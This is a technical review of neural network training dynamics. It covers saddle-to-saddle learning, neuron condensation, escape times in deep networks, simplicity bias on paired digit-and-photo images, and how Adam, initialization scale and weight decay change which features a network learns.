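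If a narrow network is at a stationary point, such as the best fit it can express, adding a ReLU neuron with zero weights leaves its function unchanged and the gradient zero. So does splitting one neuron into two that point in the same direction and together produce its output. The best fit of a one-neuron network is therefore also a stationary point of a network with 1,000 neurons, but it is usually a saddle there because the extra neurons could improve the fit.

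The routes between these points have a similar explanation. Under gradient flow, ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, as in the comparison with a $p$-neuron network, and a neuron with zero weights stays at zero. Weights that make a wide network equivalent to one with $h$ units therefore form a set that gradient flow cannot leave. If training escapes a saddle with $h$ effective units along a path close to a set with $h+1$, it tends to follow that set to its best fit, which is the next saddle.

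How a network stays effectively narrow depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | A simpler function has | Weights on a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Neuron | Lower rank | All units in a low-dimensional subspace |
| ReLU network | Neuron | Fewer kinks | Units gathered on a few directions |
| ReLU convolutional network | Kernel | Fewer distinct kernels | Units gathered on a few directions |
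| Linear self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads | A few large units, the rest near zero |

Condensation in the strict sense appears only in the two ReLU rows. In linear self-attention (attention without softmax), the unused heads stay small and need not align with the large ones.

These facts do not guarantee that training takes such a route, which also requires one unit or direction to grow well before the others. Zhang and colleagues found two causes of this uneven growth in two-layer networks, one in the data and one in the initial weights.

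In a linear network, the cause is the data's matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. This matrix has singular values $s_1>s_2>\dots$, and the weights grow along the corresponding directions at rates proportional to these values. If the weights start at size $\epsilon$, the component along the second direction is still of order $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ when the first reaches order one. The exponent is the same as in the race between two ReLU directions.

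If a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, as in linear self-attention, a few units grow ahead of the rest because of differences in their initial weights. The simplest model of this growth is $dv/dt=v^2$, whose solution is $v(t)=1/(1/v(0)-t)$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, a difference of 10%, the second is at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second is at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. With exponential growth at equal rates, the second would have reached 0.9 in both cases.

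Zhang and colleagues tested what follows from this difference:

- Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed the loss curve. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because the starting sizes of the leading heads were closer together.
- Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau from the linear network except the one at the start. In linear self-attention the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.
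- A linear network that started from large weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation, had no initial plateau but still learned in steps later. Small weights are therefore not strictly necessary, as long as the network starts close to an effectively narrow one.
- Increasing the scale of ordinary random weights gradually shortened the plateaus.

Whether a network learns in steps also depends on its activation function. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so all the neurons in a small tanh network first align with one direction. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights are not equivalent to a single neuron once the weights are large, so nothing guides the network to a one-neuron saddle. Zhang and colleagues expect tanh networks not to learn in steps in general. For ReLU, they proved the statements about stationary points and proportional weights but showed the sequence of saddles only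 in simulations.

### Depth turns exponential growth into a power law

In a network with $L$ layers and no biases, the output is a product of $L$ sets of weights. The gradient for one layer contains the weights of the other $L-1$. If all the layers have a size of about $R$ and their directions have settled, then

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=a\,R^{L-1},$$

where $a$ depends on the data and the directions. With two layers, $R$ grows exponentially. With more, its relative growth rate is $aR^{L-2}$, which is tiny at first and rises as $R$ grows. The time to grow from $\sigma$ to $r$ is

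$$T=\frac1a\ln\frac r\sigma\quad(L=2),\qquad T=\frac{\sigma^{-(L-2)}-r^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,a}\quad(L\ge3).$$

For $a=1$ and $r=0.1$, this gives:

| Starting size | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 90 | 4,950 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 990 | about 500,000 |

Making the initial weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 units to the escape time with two layers, but multiplies it by about 10 with three layers and 100 with four. Most of that time passes while the weights are smallest, so the escape is abrupt.

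Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, showed that the exponent depends on the number of small layers, whatever the total depth. They start the first $k$ layers at scale $\epsilon$ and the rest at order one, and they assume that the activation is smooth, passes through zero and has a positive slope there. This covers tanh and GELU but excludes ReLU. The escape time is then of order

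$$\frac1\Gamma\ (k=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\Gamma}\ (k=2),\qquad \frac{\epsilon^{-(k-2)}}{\Gamma}\ (k\ge3).$$

A ten-layer network with only two small layers thus escapes after a logarithmic wait, like a network with two layers.

The proof requires the small layers to grow together. Balancedness guarantees this for ReLU, but smooth activations satisfy it only approximately. Rawal and DeWeese show that the rate at which balancedness breaks down depends on $z\phi'(z)-\phi(z)$. For tanh this is about $-\tfrac23z^3$, which is less than 0.001 in size at $z=0.1$, so the layers stay nearly balanced throughout the escape.

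$\Gamma$ is the length of the average of $yx$, which equals $\mu$ on mirror-image data. For XOR-like data, $\Gamma$ is zero and the theorem does not apply. A network with small weights and a smooth activation is almost linear, so at first it can learn only a linear relation between inputs and labels. ReLU has a kink at zero however small its input is, which is why $G$ could favour four directions on XOR data even though $\mu=0$.

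A single escape can also involve several features. If the target is a sum of nonlinear features, a network with one output first grows along one combined direction, in which the features can reinforce or cancel each other. Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features toward cancellation, and the escape slowed as $1/\Gamma$ predicts. They also used inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both artificial targets and class labels. They fitted one constant at a single setting, then predicted the escape times at other initialization scales and on the other dataset. The predictions closely matched the escape times in training.

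### The first directions in a deep network

Depth also slows the turning of the weights. The whole weight vector changes direction at a speed proportional to $R^{L-2}$, so both turning and relative growth speed up as $R$ increases. Changing $\sigma$ alters how long the early path takes, but not the sequence of directions along it. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the direction can settle before the output becomes noticeable.

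Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, turned this into a theorem, extending their earlier one from networks whose output scales as $c^2$ to those whose output scales as $c^L$, with $L>2$. As before, the weights either align with a critical point of the neural correlation function $N$ or shrink toward zero, but this now takes a time of order $1/\sigma^{L-2}$. Until then, the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The theorem requires the network's gradient to be continuous, so it covers deep linear networks and powers of ReLU such as $\max(0,z)^2$, but not deep networks of ordinary ReLU.

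For ordinary ReLU, Kumar and Haupt proved that suitable critical points exist for any training data. At these points every hidden weight matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, so such a network computes the same function as one ReLU neuron. The first-layer direction is then a critical point of $G$. The early directions of a two-layer network therefore have counterparts in deeper networks.

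When Kumar and Haupt maximized $N$ by gradient ascent on 30 random datasets, the hidden matrices of their two- and three-layer ReLU networks were rank one to within numerical precision. The ReLU networks usually kept several proportional neurons in a layer, while with squared ReLU typically only one neuron per layer remained. They also trained a two-layer squared-ReLU network with 20 neurons on labels from a two-neuron network. After 50,360 steps the loss had barely changed, but only one neuron still had a noticeable share of the weights. This fits the finding that quadratic growth magnifies small differences in starting size.

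Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the critical point along which the weights grow fastest, which they call the optimal escape direction. They proved that layers closer to the output are closer to rank one. If $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$, counted from the input, then

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ge2}s_i^2}{\sum_{i\ge1}s_i^2}\le\frac{8c}{\sqrt\ell-c}\qquad\text{for }\ell>c^2.$$

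The first singular value therefore exceeds every other by a factor of at least order $\ell^{1/4}$. ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers, because most of its inputs there are already positive.

This is because a deep network uses its weights inefficiently if it passes a signal along several directions. With a fixed sum of squared weights, a layer that amplifies two directions equally gives each only $1/\sqrt2$ of the gain it could give a single direction. After ten such layers, the signal is 32 times weaker than if each layer had amplified only one direction. Fast growth is therefore possible only if most layers are nearly rank one. Once the signal in one layer is nearly rank one, it stays so in all later layers.

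The constant $c$ makes the bound weak in practice. Let $A$ be a simple upper limit on the growth speed, set by the sizes of the inputs and the loss gradient, divided by the fastest speed the network can reach. Then $c=A\sqrt{2\ln A}$. The bound is trivial unless its right-hand side is below 1, which requires $\ell>81c^2$. Even for $A=2$, this holds only from about layer 450 onward.

The measured effect is much stronger. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small initial weights, and its loss had two distinct plateaus. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared toward the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network.

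Bantzis and colleagues also give a case where the first layer does not have rank one. The data are eight equally spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, and the network has three layers. The fastest solution in which every layer has rank one escapes at a speed of $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. A solution with speed 0.5 uses first-layer neurons along $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$, and one second-layer neuron combines them into

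$$\tfrac14\max(0,\,|x_1|-|x_2|).$$

These are the four directions of the XOR network, but here they leave the origin together, as parts of one second-layer unit. A single effective unit near the output of a deep network can therefore depend on several first-layer directions. In the experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster solution.

### After the first escape

Kumar and Haupt (2025) follow the weights of deep networks further in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, building on their earlier proof that gradient flow, after leaving the origin, comes close to a saddle that depends on the early direction. In deep linear networks and those whose activation is a power of degree two or higher, neurons that were negligible in the early direction remain negligible until gradient flow nears the saddle. There, the small weights again stay small for a long time and settle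 on a direction.

In a three-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, for example, the leading terms in the small weights near the saddle involve connections between a dormant neuron in the first or second layer and active neurons in the other. Connections between two dormant neurons matter only at higher order, so new neurons first attach to the ones that are already active.

Both kinds of term are cubic in the small weights, whereas near the origin the output has degree seven in all the weights. For small weights of size $\delta$, the waiting time grows like $1/\delta$ at the later saddle and like $1/\delta^5$ at the origin, so the first plateau can be by far the longest.

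Kumar and Haupt observed in experiments, but have not proved, that the network then moved to another saddle where some neurons were still unused. Their training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, imitates this pattern. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with a chosen position and weights, and trains again.

The results for different activations do not yet add up to one theory:

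| Statement | Activation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One new neuron at each saddle, two layers | ReLU | Proved for perpendicular inputs |
| Stationary points of a narrow network persist in a wider one | Any | Proved, any depth |
| A deep network aligns before it grows | Powers of ReLU, linear | Proved |
| Deeper layers are nearly rank one in the optimal escape direction | ReLU | Proved |
| Wide deep networks find that direction | ReLU | Conjecture |
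| Escape time depends on the number of small layers | Smooth, with positive slope at zero | Proved up to constants |
| A deep network passes a whole series of saddles of rising complexity | ReLU | Conjecture |

In the last row, Bantzis and colleagues measure complexity by bottleneck rank, the smallest number of values a network could compress its input to midway without changing its output.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

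In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the kernels of a small ReLU convolutional network first aligned with one direction and later with two, as neurons do in a fully connected network. Xu and colleagues' overview also reports that kernels in the same layer group together. It reports a correlation between condensation and stronger reasoning in transformer language models, though this does not establish that condensation causes the better reasoning.

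The theory for transformers is most complete for one layer of linear self-attention. The network reads several pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ produced by an unknown linear rule and predicts $y$ for a new $x$. Kunin and colleagues derive how the heads learn this task. A dormant head turns toward the direction of largest input variance that no active head covers yet. Once it has grown, the network uses that direction in its predictions, and the next head turns toward the direction with the next-largest variance. For dormant heads of a given size, the minimum wait before one grows is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so halving the variance quadruples the minimum wait.

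Each head's output here is the product of three sets of weights, so heads grow by a power law even though the network has only one attention layer. The stationary points that Zhang and colleagues describe still exist with the softmax used in ordinary transformers, but their analysis of how the heads grow no longer applies.

The evidence for larger networks is mainly loss curves. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepwise curves in self-supervised residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A step in the loss shows that the network learned something abruptly, but not whether its kernels or heads had aligned in common directions. Zhang and colleagues add that deep networks with skip connections might grow more complex by bringing whole layers into use. They point out that large transformers can lose up to half of their deeper layers and still perform as well after a little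 further training.

Many practical loss curves have no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues take this as a sign that their approximation may hold only in some regimes, but they also mention that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps at different times.

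## Paired digit and photo images: a test on a ResNet

One way to find out which features a deep network has learned, since a loss curve cannot show this, is to train it on images with two features that each predict the label, then test it on images that pair those features at random. Shah and colleagues built such images by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photo from CIFAR-10. In training, each digit always appears with the same kind of photo, so either half is enough to predict the label. The network's errors on the randomly paired test images show which half it used. Researchers call these images domino data because they look like dominoes.

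### Networks that use only the digit

The two classes in the original version were zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), and all four classified the paired images perfectly. Shuffling the digits across images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photos had no effect. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone, so the photos were not too hard to learn. Other choices of digits and photo classes gave the same result.

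A theorem in the same paper connects this behaviour to neuron directions for a simplified synthetic dataset. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and randomly 1 or −1 for positive ones, so it also determines the label, but no single threshold on it separates the classes. The other coordinates are noise. In a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and fixed output weights, a few steps of gradient descent give every neuron a weight of magnitude about $2/\sqrt k$ on the first coordinate. The weight on the second stays smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For large $d$, all the neurons point nearly along the first axis, in either the positive or negative direction.

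The alignment function explains the difference. The average of $y\,x_1$ is 1, so the first coordinate pulls on every neuron from the start. The average of $y\,x_2$ is zero because the sign of $x_2$ is random. The second coordinate can therefore pull on a neuron only by affecting which inputs activate it, and this effect is weak for a random neuron.

The bias did not require small initial weights. Shah and colleagues trained 100-neuron networks on synthetic data with one linear coordinate and many seven-slab coordinates, multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. Every network relied on the linear coordinate alone, whether it started from He or Xavier initialization. They did not repeat this test on the domino images.

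### Training a ResNet-18 on ten classes

Tsoy and Konstantinov used domino data to look for the effect their two-layer theory predicts. They paired digit $i$ with photos from class $i$ for all ten classes. In the test images, the photo still determined the label, but the digit could come from any class.

The test used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on 37,500 paired images. Multiplying all its starting parameters by $2^{-5}$, or 1/32, imitated a small initialization. Training ran for 256 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

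At intervals during training, they fed unpaired test images through the network and recorded its last-layer features, the numbers from which it computes its output. They rescaled these features to a fixed overall size, then fitted a logistic regression on three quarters of the 10,000 test images to predict the photo's class from the features, and measured its accuracy on the rest. This procedure can detect photo information in the features even if the network's output ignores it.

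The regression's accuracy on photos peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a network trained the same way on photos alone. When the regression predicted the digit instead, its accuracy was about 99%.

Photo accuracy rose quickly at the start of training, so features learned from dominoes were at first more useful for photos than random features. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy fell by 8.13 ± 0.80 percentage points when the regression had a light penalty on large coefficients. It did not fall without the penalty, but the coefficients became about 50 times as large as with it. In the plots on Tsoy and Konstantinov's conference slides, the typical coefficient stays between roughly 11 and 16 with the penalty and rises to around 800 without it.

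### Outgrown rather than erased

A calculation shows why the two regressions could differ. Suppose one feature responds to the digit and another to the photo. Both start at size 1, and the digit feature grows to 50 while the photo feature stays at 1. After rescaling, the photo feature is a fiftieth as large as the digit feature. A regression can still use it by giving it a coefficient 50 times as large, but the penalty depends on the square of the coefficient, so it becomes 2,500 times as large. The penalized regression will therefore make little use of the photo feature, while the unpenalized one can use it as well as before.

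The results suggest that the digit features outgrew the photo features without destroying them. If training had erased the photo information, no coefficient could have recovered it, and accuracy would have fallen in both regressions. In the two-layer theory, slow neurons likewise become negligible because others grow faster. The XOR-like data could not show this happening to a useful feature, because they contained nothing useful beyond the four directions.

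Neural collapse, in which last-layer features settle into one pattern per class, could produce the same result. A network that classifies dominoes by their digits would give almost the same features to every image with a 3 on top. Information about the photo would remain only in small differences between those features, and a regression would need large coefficients to use it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov argue that simplicity bias and neural collapse have different causes. Simplicity bias, they say, appears early and comes from the interaction between layers, while neural collapse appears at the end of training and comes mainly from the last layer. But the drop they measured happened between epochs 64 and 256, when neural collapse could also have been under way.

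Weight decay, which the theory leaves out, is another possible cause. With the experiment's learning rate, momentum and decay, any part of the weights that received no gradient would shrink by a factor of about three million between epochs 64 and 256. If the photo information had depended on those random weights, coefficients 50 times as large would not have been enough to recover it. The surviving information more likely passed through weights that training kept in use. A convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere in the image, so kernels that learned to detect parts of digits also respond to edges in the photo.

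### Changing the scale and the pairing

Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated the experiment with two changes, and the network relied mainly on the digit in both.

| Training set-up | Change in photo accuracy from epoch 64 to 256, light penalty |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters multiplied by 1/32 | −8.13 ± 0.80 points |
| Ordinary starting parameters | −6.43 ± 2.43 points |
| Multiplied by 1/32, about 5% of pairs mismatched | No late drop |

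The drop was 1.7 points smaller at ordinary scale, which they took as a sign that training closer to the lazy regime preserves more of the photo features. But that difference is less than the uncertainty of the second measurement, so the experiment gives little evidence that the initialization scale matters here.

Mismatching some of the pairs had a clearer effect. The digit then corresponds to the wrong label on up to about 1,900 training images. The loss on these images stays high until the network either uses the photo or memorizes them, so the photo features keep receiving gradient after the network has learned the digits. LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence on imperfect shortcuts in XOR data is consistent with this.

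The two-layer theorems do not directly apply to a ResNet-18 because they rely on homogeneity, which a ResNet-18 does not have. Its skip connections add signals that have passed through different numbers of layers, and its normalization layers cancel part of the effect of the weights' scale. Dividing the starting parameters by 32 is therefore not equivalent to reducing $\sigma$ in a two-layer network.

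The regression also measures the information in the last layer, not the directions of neurons or kernels. Photo information could be weak in that layer even if the kernels in earlier layers pointed in many directions. The results fit the mechanism but do not establish that it operates in this network. A direct test would have to track the kernels during training and check whether those that respond to digits converge on a few directions and grow larger than the rest.

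### Looking at the weights

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, directly examined the weights of a smaller network with four fully connected layers, trained on the original two-class task. The analysis used the singular vectors of each weight matrix, which show the input directions the matrix amplifies most. After ordinary training, the first layer's top two singular vectors were digit detectors, with little signal in the photo half of the image.

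To see whether the network could learn the photos at all, Yunis prevented it from using the directions it preferred:

1. Train a network to convergence.
2. Find the input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, typically the top three, and add them to a list of blocked directions.
3. Start a new network and remove the blocked directions from its weights and gradients throughout training.
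4. Repeat with the longer list.

In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photo had no effect. In later rounds, the singular vectors picked out finer details of the digits and then began to respond to the photos. Swapping the photo eventually caused more than 60% error. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but error on new images rose because the remaining features were harder to learn.

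The network could therefore learn photo features, but it relied on them only after Yunis blocked the main digit directions. Some photo information was present even in the early rounds. A linear classifier on the networks' middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy for five early networks and 69% for five later ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty in the later figure is about 4 points, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the swapping test. Yunis also warns that both figures are probably too high because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network.

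Yunis had to block directions in each weight matrix separately for the networks to learn the photos. They did not learn them when Yunis instead treated all the weights as one long vector and blocked directions in that space. That space has so many dimensions that a new solution can be perpendicular to the old one and still use the same features.

This is closer to the two-layer theory than the ResNet experiment is, because it finds the digit detectors in a few directions of the weight matrix. It does not show that individual neurons point along those directions, since a neuron's weights can combine several singular vectors. It also does not compare growth rates.

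### Other accounts of shortcuts

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) explains shortcuts using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an explanation that doesn't require neurons to change direction. The NTK describes how a small training step on one input changes the output on another, and its top eigenfunctions are the patterns that training fits fastest. For linear networks, the paper proves that features shared by larger clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues and contribute more to the output after training. Shortcuts can still dominate the decision boundary after the margin is controlled for, so a preference for large margins is not their only cause. Experiments with ResNet-18 on real images gave similar results.

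A fixed kernel describes lazy training, so shortcuts can have an advantage in the lazy regime too. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that larger initial weights did not remove the bias.

A similar preference appears in ordinary images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied ResNet-50 on images of textures, such as fabrics and tissue samples. The network learned from a few low-frequency components, which capture broad changes in brightness and colour, even though the many high-frequency components together predicted the label better. When the low-frequency components were removed from the training images, the network learned from the others. This pattern held across random seeds. As in the domino experiments, the network could learn the harder features but did not use them while easier ones were available.

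### When more data helps

The compression account that Marty and colleagues give in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts when a network will give up a shortcut. Suppose describing a rule takes $L$ bits, and each training example costs another $D$ bits because the rule predicts its label imperfectly. For $N$ examples the total cost is $L+ND$. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a shortcut when

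$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{complex}}},$$

provided the shortcut predicts less well. If the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, the switch comes at 50,000 examples.

On the original domino data the digit predicts the label perfectly, so $D_{\text{shortcut}}=0$ and a photo rule cannot save any bits, however much data is added. If 5% of the pairs are mismatched, a rule based on the digit alone needs about 0.44 extra bits per image, or roughly 17,000 bits over 37,500 images. Adding a photo rule then shortens the total description if the rule saves more bits than it takes to describe. This fits the disappearance of the late drop, although Tsoy and Konstantinov changed only the pairing, not the number of images.

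Marty and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks to decide whether a coloured digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so only 75% of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many. Across different levels of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the idealized theory predicts a sudden change.

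More data can also make a network less robust. In another version, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and each image carried one of 100 watermarks that revealed how colour related to the label. With enough examples, the network memorized the watermarks and stopped relying on shape. It would then fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

Marty and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the description length of its rule, which they estimate from how many examples a network needs to learn it. Their theory can therefore predict when a network will switch, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. Differences in growth rate might be part of the reason.

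### Proposed remedies and their costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early, training in a lazier regime, or adding normalization layers. Stopping at epoch 64 would have avoided the 8-point drop in photo accuracy. But that accuracy never exceeded about 45%, half of what the network achieved on photos alone, so early stopping preserves only what the network has learned about the photos by then. Early stopping can also reduce accuracy on data like the training set. Accuracy on paired images doesn't reveal the drop, because a network that uses only the digit still classifies them correctly.

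The 45% figure also depends on labels that may not be available in practice. Tsoy and Konstantinov fitted the regression on 7,500 unpaired images with known photo classes. Without those labels, one would have to use the network's own output, which mostly follows the digit. The first two remedies may therefore make a network easier to adapt to a new task, but they do not stop it from using the shortcut.

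Lazier training keeps more of the random starting features, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in Chizat and colleagues' lazy image classifiers. On the domino data, the evidence that lazier training helps is an uncertain 1.7-point difference between the two initialization scales.

Normalization follows more directly from the idea that photo features are present but too small. Rescaling each channel could make both digit and photo information usable if they occupied separate channels. If every channel mixes the two, however, rescaling would have to act on combinations of channels, and it would amplify noise in the weak combinations along with the photo signal. A standard ResNet-18 already has normalization layers throughout, and they did not prevent the drop. Tsoy and Konstantinov propose adding more, citing the success of such additions in adapting networks to new tasks from few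 examples, but did not test this on the dominoes.

Shah and colleagues found that two common methods for improving robustness did not solve the problem. Combining independently trained networks helps only if they make different mistakes. On data with a noisy linear coordinate, all the networks relied on that coordinate, so combining up to ten of them left accuracy at 75%. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed examples, made networks somewhat more robust by leading them to combine several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

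Training worked better when it started from a network that already used the complex features. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-slab coordinates alone, then added the linear coordinate and trained it further. The network then used both kinds of feature. But when they mixed the pretrained weights with at least an equal share of random ones, the network used only the linear coordinate. The method also requires training data without the shortcut.

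Yunis's method does not require such data or any knowledge of what the shortcut is, but it did not scale well. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures, then adapted them to a new 100-class task. The group trained by blocking directions reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary group of independently trained networks. Yunis suspects that later networks relearned the same features in different directions. Penalizing networks for responding to images in similar ways raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the same penalty did not improve language models.

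## Adam, large initial weights and weight decay

A few directions come to dominate a network if its neurons move independently at first, grow in proportion to their own size, and finish changing direction before the network fits the data. Common training recipes can break these conditions. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, removes the link between a neuron's size and its growth. Large initial weights let the network fit the data before its neurons have changed direction. Weight decay and added noise can also align neurons with a few directions, but through a different mechanism and long after the early phase.

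### Adam removes the advantage of fast directions

Gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one learning rate $\eta$. Adam instead gives each weight $w$ its own step size. Apart from small corrections, the update is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,\frac{\text{average of recent gradients}}{\sqrt{\text{average of their squares}}}.$$

If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, the fraction is $\pm1$ and the weight moves by $\eta$ at every step, however small the gradient is. Without averaging, the update is always $\eta$ times the sign of the gradient, a simpler rule called sign descent.

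Under sign descent, early growth is linear rather than exponential. In the earlier example with two training points, gradient descent from a starting norm of $10^{-8}$ led the faster group to contribute about 630 times as much as the slower one. Under sign descent with $\eta=10^{-4}$, the weights of both groups reach about 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Gradient descent can separate even nearly tied directions if the initial weights are small enough, but under sign descent all directions grow equally fast at any initialization scale.

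With Adam, the neurons still move independently while the output is near zero. They still align, almost at once, because the first few steps outweigh the tiny random initial weights, but they align in different directions than under gradient descent. Each step is a vector whose entries are all $\pm1$, so in the plane it points along a diagonal unless one coordinate of the gradient is zero. Rotating the data can therefore change what the network learns, which is not true of gradient descent.

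### Three clusters and a bent boundary

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the two optimizers on two-dimensional data with three round clusters. In one example, the positive clusters are centred at $(0.225,\,0.3)$ and $(0.225,\,-0.3)$, and the negative cluster at $(-0.375,\,0)$. The best possible boundary bends around the negative cluster.

For data of this kind, gradient flow provably turns every positive neuron toward $(1,0)$ and every negative one toward $(-1,0)$, so the boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. Sign descent instead turns each positive neuron toward $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. The negative neurons alternate between steps along the two left-hand diagonals, so on average they move toward $(-1,0)$. For a very wide network, the boundary is then $3x_1+|x_2|=0$.

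The pull on a single neuron shows the cause. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1, the horizontal pull on a positive neuron at 10° to the horizontal axis is about 31 times as strong as the vertical pull. The combined pull points at only 1.8°, so gradient descent turns the neuron toward the axis. Sign descent makes both components the same size, so it turns the neuron toward 45°.

The straight boundary passes closer to the positive clusters than it needs to:

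| Boundary | Distance to the positive centres | Distance to the negative centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: $x_1=0$ | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Sign descent: $3x_1+\lvert x_2\rvert=0$ | 0.308 | 0.356 |
| Halfway between the centres: $2x_1+\lvert x_2\rvert=0$ | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The theorems assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. With fixed output weights, neurons do not grow exponentially even under gradient descent. The theorems therefore show how Adam changes where neurons end up, but not how it affects the differences in their growth rates.

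The straight boundary also depends on the spread of the clusters. When each cluster shrinks to a point, gradient descent leaves about 30% of the positive neurons pointing at a single positive cluster, so the boundary bends slightly. With Adam, about 59% of the positive neurons point in tilted directions, so the boundary bends more.

In experiments with 5,000 examples, 1,000 neurons and the logistic loss, Adam again learned a bent boundary and gradient descent learned a straight one. Their test accuracies differed by only 0.32 percentage points, or 0.60 with the clusters closer together. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained on batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary bent less. A possible explanation is that sampling noise enlarges the average squared gradient, so Adam amplifies weak but consistent gradients less.

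Neurons trained with Adam can still align along a few directions. Xu and colleagues used Adam to train a network with one convolutional layer on MNIST, starting from weights with a standard deviation of about $10^{-8}$. The layer's 32 kernels ended up pointing in two opposite directions.

### Adam on data with shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on data where an easy feature usually, but not always, predicts the label. For most of these tests, they report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples that share the same label and the same value of the easy feature.

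| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut), worst group | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences), worst group | 54.4% | 67.2% |
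| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst group | 43.7% | 69.6% |

In the first test, a linear model agreed with the SGD-trained network on 95.5% of test images and with the Adam-trained network on 84%. The Adam-trained network had therefore learned a less linear boundary, as it had with the cluster data.

On the dominoes, the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Adam's worst-group accuracy of 14.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network mostly followed the digit in that group. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the images, Adam's accuracy in that group was 0.2%. Adam's advantage is clearer after refitting the last layer on balanced data, which shows that the network's internal features contained more information about the photo under Adam.

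The evidence from the last four rows is mixed. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, Adam also raised average accuracy by about 11 points, so SGD may have trained the language model badly. On MultiNLI, average accuracy differed by less than 2 points while worst-group accuracy differed by 13, which is better evidence that the networks relied on different features. All four tests started from pretrained networks, so the theory of small random weights does not apply to them directly.

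A further experiment varied the scale of the initial weights. The label depended on eight of 50 random signs, and one other sign agreed with the label 90% of the time. At 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the usual scale, SGD reached test accuracies of 95.0%, 96.1% and 89.6%, while Adam stayed between 97.8% and 98.1%, so the scale mattered less under Adam. SGD was no less accurate at the two smaller scales than at the usual one, although the theory of early alignment requires small weights.

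### Large weights: fitting before turning

With large initial weights, the network fits the labels before its neurons can align. While the errors are large, $m$ balanced neurons of norm $R$ turn at a speed that does not depend on $R$, but their combined output can change at a speed of order $mR^2$. If $mR^2=100$, the output reaches labels of size one after about 0.01 units of time, up to constants that depend on the data. By then the neurons have turned by only about half a degree, and they turn very little afterwards because the errors are small. If $mR^2=10^{-4}$ and the neurons grow at a rate of 0.1, the output takes about 46 units of time to reach order one, which gives most neurons time to align.

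Large weights also end the neurons' independence early, because each neuron soon responds to errors that the others have already reduced.

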